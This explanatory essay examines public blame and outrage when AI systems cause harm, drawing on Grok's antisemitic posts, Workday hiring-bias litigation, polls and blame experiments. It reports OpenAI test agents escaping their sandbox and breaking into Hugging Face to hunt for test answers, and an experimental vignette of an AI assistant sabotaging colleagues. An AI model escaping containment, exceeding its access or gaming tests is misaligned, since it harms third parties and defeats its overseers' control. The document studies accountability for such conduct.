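In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on Elon Musk's social network X, publicly replied to users with antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users shared screenshots within minutes. xAI deleted posts the same day and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later the company apologised and explained that a faulty update had made Grok echo users' extremist posts for about 16 hours.

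Nyilasy and colleagues cite the Grok episode as a sign that people tend to blame AI. It is at least as good an example of people blaming a company, since critics mostly blamed xAI and Musk. Civil-rights groups condemned xAI for letting it happen, and a Polish minister said he would report the company to the European Commission. Musk said that Grok had complied too readily with users' prompts, which shifted some of the responsibility to the users.

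Several experimental findings suggest that the Grok episode would provoke strong anger. In experiments by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, participants put more blame on the people behind an AI when it gave openly sexist or racist reasons. Grok's words were openly prejudiced, whereas a hiring program only gives out star ratings, and observers have to guess whether anything like prejudice lies behind them. Bigman and colleagues also found that participants were as outraged at a hiring program with sexist makers as at a sexist man. Many of Grok's critics already thought Musk was too friendly to the far right, and days before the episode, Grok's maker, xAI, had instructed it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

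An employee who had posted the same things from a company account would almost certainly have been fired. Outrage got the posts removed very quickly, and xAI repaired Grok and released a new version of the underlying model the next day. The outrage doesn't seem to have driven away the US Department of Defense, which announced a contract with xAI less than a week after the posts. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and three other AI companies received similar ones.

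### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the test answers and had accessed five customer datasets. It disclosed the attack before anyone had named the attacker. OpenAI took days to notice that its own system was responsible, as Stimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

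The first dispute was about how to describe the hacking event that OpenAI blamed on its AI models. When the Associated Press published *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), two days after OpenAI's announcement, people were already arguing about how far such agents can act on their own, which affects who looks guilty. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to words like "rogue" because they suggest that a machine formed its own intentions. They point out that OpenAI's staff saw warning signs from late May, and that in early July the staff resumed the tests after discovering a serious compromise of the company's own systems. They argue that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved "risk building the company's defense for it".

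This was an opinion article, but psychologists could test its claim that the wording shields companies. The closest evidence, from Joo and from Hou and colleagues, is mixed. Giving an AI a name and a personality moved a little blame away from the company in one study, but humanlike wording alone made little or no difference.

The investigating officials did not excuse the company. By early November, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of four individual states were investigating the incident. Members of the coalition say OpenAI failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

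California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists what the state wants:

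- court orders to end the practices
- $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the state's law on unfair competition
- restitution of money or property that the company obtained improperly
- any profits from the violations

A large part of the case is about what OpenAI's managers did afterwards. Bonta alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. The state's lawyers also accuse OpenAI of having "thwarted" the investigation (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If there was a cover-up, people can resent it without having any view on whether software can be guilty.

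OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The court has not yet ruled.

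The facts resemble Carro and Lagnado's story of a bank-hacking AI with a negligent developer, where participants blamed the developer most but also put a lot of blame on the AI. In the real case, all the formal responsibility has gone to the company. We can infer little from this about how people feel about the agents, because nobody can sue a program, so Bonta would have had to name OpenAI whatever Californians thought.

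A lawsuit also doesn't measure public anger. Bonta is an elected official and may well have expected voters to approve. But at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and adults, so state officials were willing to sue the company even without the break-in.

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have pursued the employee, and OpenAI might have presented itself as another victim. Because agents did it, there was no individual hacker for people to be angry at. A company could therefore face more outrage over a machine's act than over an employee's, even if people feel less outrage at the machine than they would at the employee.

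### How soon people could see the harm

The five organisations took very different amounts of time to act, and the delay depended more on who could see the harm than on how people feel about machines.

| Case | Harm or bias began | Public learned of it | Organisation stopped or changed the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's hiring tool | By 2015 | October 2018 | By early 2017 |
| Exam grades in England | 13 August 2020 | The same day | 17 August 2020 |
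| Dutch risk scores | 2013 | Mostly from 2018 | 2020 |
| Grok's posts | July 2025 | Within minutes | The same day |
| Hugging Face break-in | 10 July 2026 | 16 July (OpenAI's part: 21 July) | From 23 July 2026 |

Grok's posts were public and the exam grades reached everyone at once, and both led to changes within days. A rejected job applicant or a parent accused of fraud sees only one decision and can't compare it with others. Dastin quotes critics of automated hiring who said in 2018 that applicants might never know an employer was using such a program.

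Vignette experiments skip the stage of discovering the discrimination. In the AeonTech stories, an audit had already established it. In real cases, a difference in anger at algorithms and people matters only after someone has discovered the discrimination. It's unclear whether software makes that harder. Applicants can't see inside a program, but Amazon's engineers could test theirs and found the problem within about a year, faster than most employers discover that a recruiter is biased.

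### What the autumn 2026 polls measure

Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the US and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say "too fast" (76%) than Republicans (54%). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same week, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

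Americans' negative views of AI are not just a result of how survey questions are worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that had recruited people at random and weighted the results to match the adult population. In every survey, more people were negative than positive, although the size of the gap depended on the question, and many people chose a neutral answer when there was one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

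These figures are not evidence against an outrage deficit. The pollsters asked mostly about the future or about AI as a whole, and described no particular act, victim or culprit that might provoke outrage. People who worry that AI will take their job or endanger humanity may still be indifferent to a biased résumé filter, or less angry at it than at a biased recruiter. The pollsters also didn't compare reactions to harm done by AI with reactions to the same harm done by a person.

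Two Quinnipiac surveys offer a rough check on how far general unease about AI follows particular harms. In March and September 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. Between the two surveys, the break-in at Hugging Face made national news for weeks and set off half a dozen official investigations. It had no visible effect on the answers. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. People may have thought a break-in at a technology company was irrelevant to their daily lives, or other news may have pushed opinion the other way.

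One of Quinnipiac's questions does compare people with machines. 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. This may not support the theory that people care most about malice, because concern also depends on how likely a harm seems. Someone who thinks criminals with AI are a more immediate threat than rogue agents would give the same answer without being angrier at the criminals.

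Unease could still affect how people react when something goes wrong. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the third study by Bigman and colleagues, discrimination by a program raised anger less than discrimination by a person, but annoyance that a program was used at all offset the difference. If unease has the same effect outside the laboratory, its growth since 2021 should have made the public angrier at companies whose software does harm, but no more likely to see malice in the software.

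### Why famous cases are a biased sample

Most of these cases are famous because people were angry, so anyone who looks only at scandals will find plenty of outrage at algorithms, whether or not harms caused by algorithms provoke less outrage than harms caused by people.

Comparing only the cases that make national news can hide most of a real difference in anger. Suppose that the anger provoked by harms follows a bell curve, and that harms caused by machines provoke 0.35 standard deviations less on average than harms caused by people. Suppose also that a case makes national news only if it provokes at least two standard deviations more anger than the average harm caused by a person. Then about 2.3% of the harms caused by people would make the news, and about 0.9% of those caused by machines. But among the cases in the news, the average difference in anger would be only about 0.04 standard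 deviations, or a ninth of the true gap. The 0.35 comes from the hiring experiments, where it describes differences between readers instead of cases, so the exact figures mean little. Still, with any high threshold, a real deficit would mostly reduce the number of machine harms that become scandals, rather than the anger at those that do.

To find harms that got little publicity, researchers would need a list compiled without regard to publicity, such as all the discrimination complaints that a regulator upheld in a given year. They could then compare how much news coverage and how many angry posts the cases involving software received with the figures for the other cases. Leach and colleagues' study of petitions shows that measuring outrage in large numbers of posts is feasible. This design would still miss harms that nobody complained about, which may be more common when the victims don't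 know that a program judged them.

News coverage could also hide a deficit in outrage. Discrimination by an algorithm is still more novel than discrimination by a manager, so editors may keep giving it more space even if readers care less about each case.

None of the five cases has a close match in which people caused the harm, and the nearest substitutes differ in ways that matter more than whether a person or an algorithm was responsible. For example, Walmart's critics could point to named women and decades of pay records, and teachers in England in 2021 gave most students better grades than an exam would have. How people acted on their anger also depended on their circumstances. Thousands of teenagers with the same grievance on the same morning could organise a protest by the weekend, while Dutch parents whom the state had labelled as frauds had good reason to keep quiet.

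## What weaker anger would mean for correcting deployed systems

Before anyone corrects a biased hiring program, somebody usually has to notice that, say, older applicants keep losing out, and work out that the program is the cause. They have to care enough to complain, and the complaint has to reach a person or company that can change the program and does.

Anger probably matters most when people decide whether to act and when a company decides whether it can safely ignore them. Bigman and colleagues end their paper with a broader warning that discrimination may more easily "go unnoticed and unopposed" when an algorithm is responsible. Participants in their experiments were told about the discrimination, so the results can't show whether people are less likely to notice it when an algorithm is responsible.

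### Noticing a harm and tracing it to a system

Automated discrimination often goes unnoticed, mostly for reasons that have little to do with anger. Xenidis (2025) lists several in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*. People harmed by a system usually can't see how it works, the organisations that build and use it often don't test it enough, and some systems rely on proxies for characteristics like sex or ethnicity.

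It can even be hard to find out that a system exists. Finland requires public bodies to publish information about the automated decision systems they use, but good registers of such systems are rare, so the agencies that investigate discrimination may not know where to start. When French campaigners requested the code of a program that scores families on benefits for their risk of fraud, the welfare agency gave them only older versions and blacked out parts of the lists of variables.

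Derek Mobley, who brought the best-known American lawsuit over AI in hiring, had to guess that software was rejecting him. Since 2017 he had applied for over 100 jobs at companies that used recruiting tools from the software firm Workday, and had got none of them. He inferred that the rejections were automated because, according to the trade publication HR Dive, they often came immediately or in the middle of the night. That was a sensible inference, but the timing doesn't suggest that the software was biased, because a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence, can also produce a rejection at 2 a.m.

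Tracing a rejection to a particular program is harder still. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of Mobley's case that concerns age. In November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group, arguing there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says in its filings that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

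If that's right, a rejected applicant can't tell from the outcome whether AI was involved. Even then, that wouldn't show that the AI treated people fairly, and the court has not yet ruled on Workday's arguments. However angry they are, most applicants can't find out what happened without records that only Workday or the employers could have.

Jago and Laurin documented a belief that algorithms discriminate less than humans do, and this belief could still cause both the outrage deficit and the failure to notice. Anger can also help others notice, because angry people talk to friends and journalists. If people complain less loudly about a program than about a recruiter, other victims may take longer to realise that they weren't alone.

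### What people do once they know

Experimental results are mixed on whether people are less willing to oppose discrimination by machines than by humans. In Bigman and colleagues' study, Norwegian technology workers demanded remedies about as strongly when a program had discriminated as when a person had, and Akay and colleagues found no reliable difference in willingness to protest or donate. But in Hu and colleagues' Chinese experiments, people were clearly less inclined to act against an AI. All these studies measured what people said they would do or wanted done, not what they later did.

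*Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* (2026), a study from Hong Kong Baptist University, surveyed 705 people online about harm caused by a company's AI, such as discrimination. Respondents judged whether the harm was intentional, whether the company was accountable and whether its own negligence was the cause. These judgments were linked to anger and empathy, which in turn predicted how far people forgave the company and how much they wanted regulators to intervene. The study concludes that the public wants both to repair its relationship with the company and to have AI regulated.

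This suggests that a company can win forgiveness without ending the demand for new rules. But people who already wanted AI regulated may have been angrier at the company, and a survey can't establish which came first. The survey also didn't compare harm by AI with harm by people, so it can't show whether an outrage deficit would reduce the demand for regulation.

Some people who feel wronged by an algorithm would rather retaliate than complain. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 835 participants in total. Some participants imagined that an AI agent at a business such as a restaurant had discriminated against them, while the others read nothing about discrimination. All then read about a customer who could cheat a business that used AI. In two experiments, the customer could keep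 quiet about being undercharged, for instance when a bill came to 220 instead of 260. In the other two, the customer could use an expired coupon.

In every experiment, participants who had imagined discrimination were more willing to do the same. The differences were about 0.8 to 1.5 points on a 7-point scale, although average willingness stayed below the midpoint. Sun and colleagues attribute this to people expecting to feel less guilty, and report that anger did not explain it. But as they describe the procedure, only the participants who had read about discrimination rated their anger. If so, the analysis couldn't properly test whether anger explained the difference between the groups.

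The experiments also had no group that imagined discrimination by a person, so they can't show whether there is an outrage deficit. They are relevant because this kind of retaliation gives a company no useful information. A restaurant that loses 40 on a bill doesn't learn that its software discriminates. Sun and colleagues point out that businesses can reduce the cheating by making AI agents better at avoiding and detecting errors. Doing only that would leave the discrimination unchanged.

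### A small example with invented numbers

A weak early step limits all the later ones, because fewer cases reach them. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 cases of hiring discrimination. Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous steps.

| Case | Someone notices | Finds the cause | Acts | Reaches the right party | That party fixes it | Corrected per 1,000 |
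|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recruiter | 40% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40 |
| Program, with less anger | 40% | 80% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 36 |
| Program, harder to notice | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| Program, with less anger and harder to notice | 20% | 80% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 18 |
| The same program, but easier to fix | 20% | 80% | 45% | 50% | 90% | 32 |
| Program, with less anger but regular audits | 60% | 80% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 54 |

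In this example, weaker anger leads to 4 fewer corrections and poorer noticing leads to 20 fewer, but only because the example cuts the chance of acting by a tenth and the chance of noticing by half. A cut of a tenth at any step would have the same effect. A reason to worry more about noticing is that software could plausibly halve the chance of it, whereas no experiment has shown that weaker anger would halve the number of people who act.

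The experiments can't show what percentage weaker the anger is, because rating scales don't support exact ratios. In Bigman and colleagues' UK sample, outrage averaged 6.22 for a person and 5.93 for a program on a scale from 1 to 7, an apparent drop of 4.7%. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 0 to 6, the drop would be 5.6%. Neither figure measures how much less angry people are, let alone how much less likely they are to complain.

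A small drop in average anger could also greatly reduce the number of people who complain. Suppose only the angriest 10% of those who hear about a biased recruiter complain, and anger follows a bell curve. If anger at a program is 0.35 standard deviations lower, the average gap in the hiring experiments, only about 5% would complain about the program.

Whether that matters depends on how many people hear about the case. If 100 people do, at least one will almost certainly complain, whether about the program or the recruiter. If only five do, the chance that anyone complains is 41% for the recruiter and 23% for the program. An outrage deficit would therefore do the most damage where few people know about the harm, such as in a small company where only a few employees witness it.

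### Reaching somebody who can change the system

A complaint about a biased program can fail because everyone involved says someone else made the decision. Workday says it is only a vendor and that its customers choose whom to hire. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that the employee who approves a program's recommendations may be unable to question them, because the employee can't see the reasoning behind them and has to get through applications quickly. If applicants direct their anger at this employee, they may get someone disciplined without changing the program.

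Companies also try the opposite argument. In 2024, Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its customer-service chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after booking. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible. Connecticut has gone further by barring employers, since October 2026, from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

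Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the journal PNAS, argue that blame directed at an AI can help investigators find the people responsible. They agree that an AI can't be morally responsible and that blaming it can protect the company behind it. But they think that what people say when they blame an AI is a clue to what went wrong:

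| Kind of blame | What people say | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The system may be too opaque |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The organisation may have given the system too much authority |
| Condemnation | "The AI is unethical" | Its design, training or use may have violated social norms |

This is a sensible way to read complaints, but Killoran and Park haven't tested whether it leads investigators to the right cause. A person who says "I don't know how it works" may be describing a secretive company or just a complicated product. If people condemn machines less readily than humans, an organisation that uses condemnation to set its priorities will also underestimate the harm its machines do.

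Killoran and Park's main example also shows how little people may blame an organisation. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, over its use of a program, nH Predict. They allege that the program wrongly denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew the program had a 90% error rate but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made all coverage decisions.

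The 90% figure is based on how often appeals succeeded. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. But if the figure of under 1% is right, very few patients who were denied care appealed. Illness, paperwork and not knowing that an appeal might work are more likely reasons than lack of anger, since a family whose sick parent loses care has plenty to be angry about. Even a successful appeal corrects only one decision and leaves the program unchanged.

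### When one AI's behaviour damages the reputation of others

A company has less reason to fix its AI if its competitors share the damage to its reputation. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether a wrong by one AI makes people think worse of others. In their story, an office assistant, either human or AI, deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind with work. Colleagues can't do their jobs, and many get into trouble for it. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software by the usual procedure.

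Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do immoral things, such as breaking the law, and how likely its group was to do them. In the first experiment, with 720 Americans, the group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In the second, with 684, the assistant was named Ezal, and the group was either AIs or humans in general.

| Group that participants rated | After a neutral act | After an immoral act |
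|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad chatbot assistant damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants about as much as one bad human assistant damaged that of human assistants. The bad chatbot also damaged the reputation of AIs in general, by about d = 0.8, while the bad human did not damage that of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as much more alike than humans.

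The standard isn't clearly unfair. People meet thousands of others, so a story about one more person should hardly change their view of humanity, while most participants had much less experience of AI. Even after reading about the bad AI, participants also rated humans in general as more likely than AIs to act immorally.

If people do generalise like this outside experiments, it could either help or hinder correction. Careful companies would suffer for their competitors' mistakes, which gives them a reason to support common safety rules. But the company at fault would suffer only part of the damage, and customers who think all AIs are equally bad have no reason to switch to a better one. The generalisation might also be brief. Participants rated the group immediately after reading the story, and Quinnipiac's polls showed no visible change in Americans' general expectations of AI after the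 Hugging Face break-in.

### A law that doesn't require bad motives

Some corrections don't depend on anybody thinking that a machine or its maker meant harm. In the United States, an employer can break discrimination law by using a hiring method that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of discrimination, called disparate impact, in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

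A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has up to three stages. First, the applicants must show that a particular method substantially disadvantages their group. The employer can then defend the method by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refused to use an equally effective method that would do less harm.

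Suppose a screening program passes 50% of men and 30% of women (again, invented figures). The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.6. Since 1978, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though not as proof. This test does not depend on intent, whereas Bigman and colleagues' liability study was about intentional discrimination.

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing how this law applies to a company that sells hiring software. Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled, and by late 2025 he was claiming disparate impact on all three grounds, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The judge, Rita Lin, had rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. But she accepted that it could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting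 and advancing applicants to its software, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed several further claims to proceed:

- Claims under California's employment discrimination law can go ahead even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. Under this law, Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.
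- One applicant, a cancer survivor with asthma, can argue that the software used medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as proxies for disability.

Lin threw out another applicant's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a claim that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same methods to hire its own staff. The applicants had added both without permission. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that two weeks later she refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

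These rulings do not establish that Workday's software discriminates. At this stage the judge only asks whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true. Workday denies the allegations. It says that its software assesses only job qualifications and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

The case also shows that plaintiffs face other obstacles even when they don't have to prove motive. Workday says the data from the case doesn't include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Mobley sued in February 2023, and the next hearing, on whether the applicants can sue as a group, is in March 2027. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to the states and to people like Mobley.

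In May 2025, however, Judge Lin let Mobley's lawyers tell other applicants that they might have a claim. Workday had warned that there could be hundreds of millions of them, but Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

### Finding bias without waiting for a complaint

An audit can reveal discrimination before any victim suspects it. Auditors can give a program thousands of pairs of résumés that differ only in a detail such as attendance at a women's college, and compare the scores. A human recruiter given the same test would soon notice something odd. Bigman and colleagues add that algorithms can help detect discrimination by humans, since a program trained on past decisions may reproduce their bias in a measurable form.

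A program is also easier to change than a person, and a single update can reach every employer that uses it. This advantage is smaller for a product like Workday's. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each customer switches on and configures the AI features for itself, so a change by Workday may not fix every customer's version. Amazon's engineers had full control of their hiring tool and still could not be sure they had fixed it.

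Companies sometimes correct a system because of their own testing, as Amazon did when it abandoned its hiring program without public pressure. But the families suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knew its program made errors and kept using it because doing so was profitable. If an unfair system is profitable, somebody outside the company may have to force the change.

New York City requires employers to have hiring programs audited for bias every year. The auditors calculate ratios like the one above for sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. Mills reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the law doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't make an employer stop using a program that does badly.

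Enforcement has been weak too. The state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found that the city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. We can't tell whether New Yorkers complained so little because they didn't mind the programs or because they didn't know about them. But audits should find problems even when nobody complains, and they can't do that reliably if the city waits for complaints before enforcing them.

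The EU's AI Act addresses several of the steps for what it calls high-risk systems, which include hiring programs. Developers will have to check training data for bias, keep technical records, monitor the systems in use and report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights. Employers who use such a system will have to tell applicants. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for hiring programs and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

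Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the United States in June 2026, companies that build the most advanced models would have to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities. Montgomery points out that the bill is not aimed at hiring software, so it would not help someone like Mobley.

Audits and reporting rules still depend partly on anger, because legislators rarely pass such rules unless voters or campaigners demand them. Anger at one scandal can lead to a law that later exposes hundreds of cases nobody was angry about. An outrage deficit could therefore do harm indirectly by making such laws less likely. But Americans already want more regulation of AI in general, so weaker anger at particular biased programs may not matter much to whether these laws pass.

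Companies can also reduce outrage without making their programs fairer. Bigman and colleagues suggest that a company could limit public anger by having a diverse team develop its algorithms. A diverse team might build a better program, but in their experiment the makers' good reputation reduced outrage at the same discrimination. Regulators who used public anger to decide which systems to inspect would look less closely at a company with a good reputation.

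### When an AI agent chooses the harmful means

A hiring program is given the task of scoring people, and it does harm by scoring them unfairly. An AI agent can also do harm by choosing a bad method for an acceptable goal, like the AI that hacked a bank when its user asked for money. Most of the evidence for an outrage deficit comes from the first kind of harm, and only part of it applies to the second.

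Biased hiring programs and break-ins by AI agents differ most in what is hard to discover. An employer knows which program scored its applicants, but the bias may show up only across thousands of applications. A break-in is obviously wrong once someone finds it, but it can be hard to work out who did it, as in the Hugging Face case. The agents' developer may have the only complete records of what they did, so outsiders may have to rely on the company to disclose evidence against itself.

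The motive theory gives less reason to expect an outrage deficit when an agent seems to do harm on purpose. The best evidence on this comes from Manoli and colleagues, whose AI assistant sabotaged its colleagues' work to get itself out of trouble. Participants rated how likely the assistant was to do other immoral things:

| Assistant that did the sabotage | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
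| AI | 4.53 | 5.17 |
| Human | 5.30 | 5.58 |

In both experiments, people thought worse of the human than of the AI, with gaps of about d = 0.6 and d = 0.4 implied by the reported figures. Manoli and colleagues write that participants in the first experiment judged the chatbot more harshly, but their own averages show the reverse. People also blamed the AI that hacked a bank less than a man who did the same. So people may be more lenient towards an AI even when it acts deliberately, but neither set of experiments measured anger, and we don't know whether any gap in outrage would be larger or smaller than in hiring.

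Agents are harder to correct. An auditor can compare how often a hiring program passes men and women, but an agent has no pass rate that would show whether it would break into computers. Testers have to imagine when it might do so, and a developer who trains it to avoid one bad method can't be sure that it won't use another. Disparate-impact law doesn't help a company whose data an agent has stolen, which is partly why California's case against OpenAI relies on other laws.

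It can make sense to generalise from one AI agent to many. Thousands of copies of an agent may run on the same model, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, whereas one recruiter's sexism is little evidence about other recruiters. It is therefore reasonable to distrust every copy after a single incident, and that distrust puts pressure on the company that can fix the model. If people distrust all AI instead, much of that pressure falls on companies that can't fix it.
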